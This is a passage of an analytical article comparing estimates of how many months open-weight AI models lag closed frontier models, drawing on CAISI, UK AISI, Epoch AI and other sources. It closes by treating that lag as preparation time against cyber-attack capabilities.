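The LessWrong analysis has the clearest evidence that public benchmarks understate how far open models lag, since the lag it measured was almost twice as long on the eight private benchmarks as on the nine public ones. Both lags were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown by the time of the analysis. The two sets share no benchmarks, so one unusual benchmark is unlikely to explain the matching trends.

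President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate Chinese models. In 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models and found them behind the best American ones. It found the same for Kimi K2 Thinking that November (CAISI, 2025). In May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI's method comes from school testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question, choosing the values that best explain which models solved which questions. The chance that a model solves a question is

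1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI converts the models' abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The models were almost level on three public mathematics tests, where V4 scored 96% or 97%. V4 was far behind on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language (44% against GPT-5.5's 78%), and on ARC-AGI-2, a partly private test of abstract puzzles (46% against 79%). But it was also far behind on a public set of hacking challenges (32% against 71%), so private questions explain only part of the long lag. The mix of skills tested also matters.

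CAISI's duties include advancing American leadership in AI, so a reader might suspect it of choosing tests that favor American models. It says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which should reduce that risk. Its next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was also more favorable to the open model. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

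### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long it takes open models to match closed ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

It did less well on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. A model may also stall because it can't keep to a long plan, rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

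Results for Kimi K3, released in July, varied even more with the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, building the parts of a website that users see. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well below the newest closed models. On average it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

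These results also bear on an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. K3's release ten weeks later hardly counts against this estimate, because K3 came close to the frontier in general ability, not in hacking. Many people nonetheless thought K3 had disproved it, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted the estimate with the release.

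In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on its hacking index, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a very different test, in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Published | Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI | Separate benchmarks | 5 to 22 |
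| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3.5 |
| Spring 2026 | LessWrong analysis | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| Spring 2026 | LessWrong analysis | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, daily average for 2026 | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
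| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the spread remains even when everyone tests the same model. The next table gives the lag in months for two open models and the closed model each matched.

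| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own claims | 2 (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4) | 2 (just above Claude Opus 4.7, coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| UK AISI's simulated attack | More than 7 (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Almost 7 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
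| CAISI, general ability | 8 (GPT-5) | 6 (GPT-5.2) |

The most likely reason is that open developers tune their models more closely to public tests. Lambert assumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but he calls it "incredibly naive" to attribute their standing to this alone. In his experience, the open models are strong but less robust, and handle long documents less well.

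Faulty hosting could have the opposite effect and make the lag look too long, especially on private tests, according to the LessWrong analysis. Many people who run private benchmarks send their questions to outside companies that host open models and promise not to keep any data. These companies sometimes run the models with small, hard-to-detect errors that lower the scores. Faulty hosting can't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the models on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

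Even a correctly hosted model can score lower if it is poorly set up. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a special prompt from Z.ai. UK AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

Public comparisons also leave out unreleased closed models. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Counting from then, the lag for GPT-4 would be more than 23 months instead of 16. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In CAISI's test of attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine, that model scored 57%, compared with 38% for the publicly available Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. A lag that counts only public models is the right measure for customers, but it understates how far ahead the leading companies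 are.

The measured lag also depends on which open models are counted. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone who can't use Chinese models faces a lag of about six months. A good model may also be missing from an index until enough people have tested it. When Epoch AI published its 2025 estimate, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 did not yet have ECI scores, so Epoch warned that its figure for the latest gap was probably too large.

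### Does the lag halve with each era?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag is shrinking fast. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). For each era, they measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model. They conclude that this time has halved with each era, a pattern they call "remarkably consistent".

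Open models took 19.7 months to match GPT-3.5 and 8.5 months to match o1. The third lag was measured using four tests of programming, web research and office work. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which independently supports the six-month figure.

Whether these numbers show halving depends on choices that could reasonably have gone another way:

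| Choice of figures | Early scaling | Reasoning | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents era starts with Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.7 | 8.5 | 4.8 |
| Agents era starts with GPT-5.2 | 19.7 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Arena votes for GPT-3.5, thresholds for o1 | 12 | 4.3 | 4.8 or 6 |

The last fall is only 29% if the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Opus 4.5 because most experts date the start of the era to it, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests. The bottom row shows no decline after the first era. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, open models had still not caught up with o1 after 11 months, according to the 2025 post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

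Three numbers are also too few to establish a trend. If the true lag never changed and the measurements varied at random, they would still come out in falling order one time in six. The lag also can't keep halving for long. If it did, the next two lags would be about two and a half months and then just over one, but training a leading model typically takes about three months. Open developers could match a closed model that quickly only if they had nearly caught up before it came out.

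The article's own account of each era suggests that the lag grows and shrinks in cycles rather than declining steadily. A leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it was done and close the gap. A lag measured late in an era will therefore look short, but the next advance can lengthen it again.

Repeated measurements by the same method are a better guide, and several showed the lag shrinking during 2026. UK AISI's estimate for hacking was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, then fell to 4 to 7. CAISI's fell from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2, though those models came out less than two months apart. On Raschka's index, R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. In July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine.

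I think the lag probably shortened in 2026 after growing in 2025. The evidence for a longer-term decline is weaker. Raschka's chart shows Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind in July 2024, about the same as K3.1 Pro, but the chart starts in May 2024 and might miss an older closed model that was just as good.

A shorter lag in months doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 about six months behind and added that "the months are denser now". Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 213 days on average in the first era and every 51 days in the current one, so three months now covers almost two releases.

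### The lag as warning time

Safety planners use the lag to estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone. When a closed model learns to break into computer networks, its developer can watch for misuse and ban accounts. Nobody can do this for an open model running on a criminal's own machine. UK AISI therefore treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses.

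Planners need to know how far behind open models will be, but the available estimates only measure past lags. UK AISI warns that its estimate of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. The cautious choice is to plan for the short end of the range, because finishing early is a smaller problem than finishing late.

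An open model can also be dangerous well before it matches the best closed one. Kimi K3 completed the whole of the simulation "The Last Ones" in one attempt out of ten, although the simulation, unlike real networks, has no active defenders. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. For this kind of threat, the important date is when an open model first becomes capable of the damage, no matter how far ahead closed models are by then.
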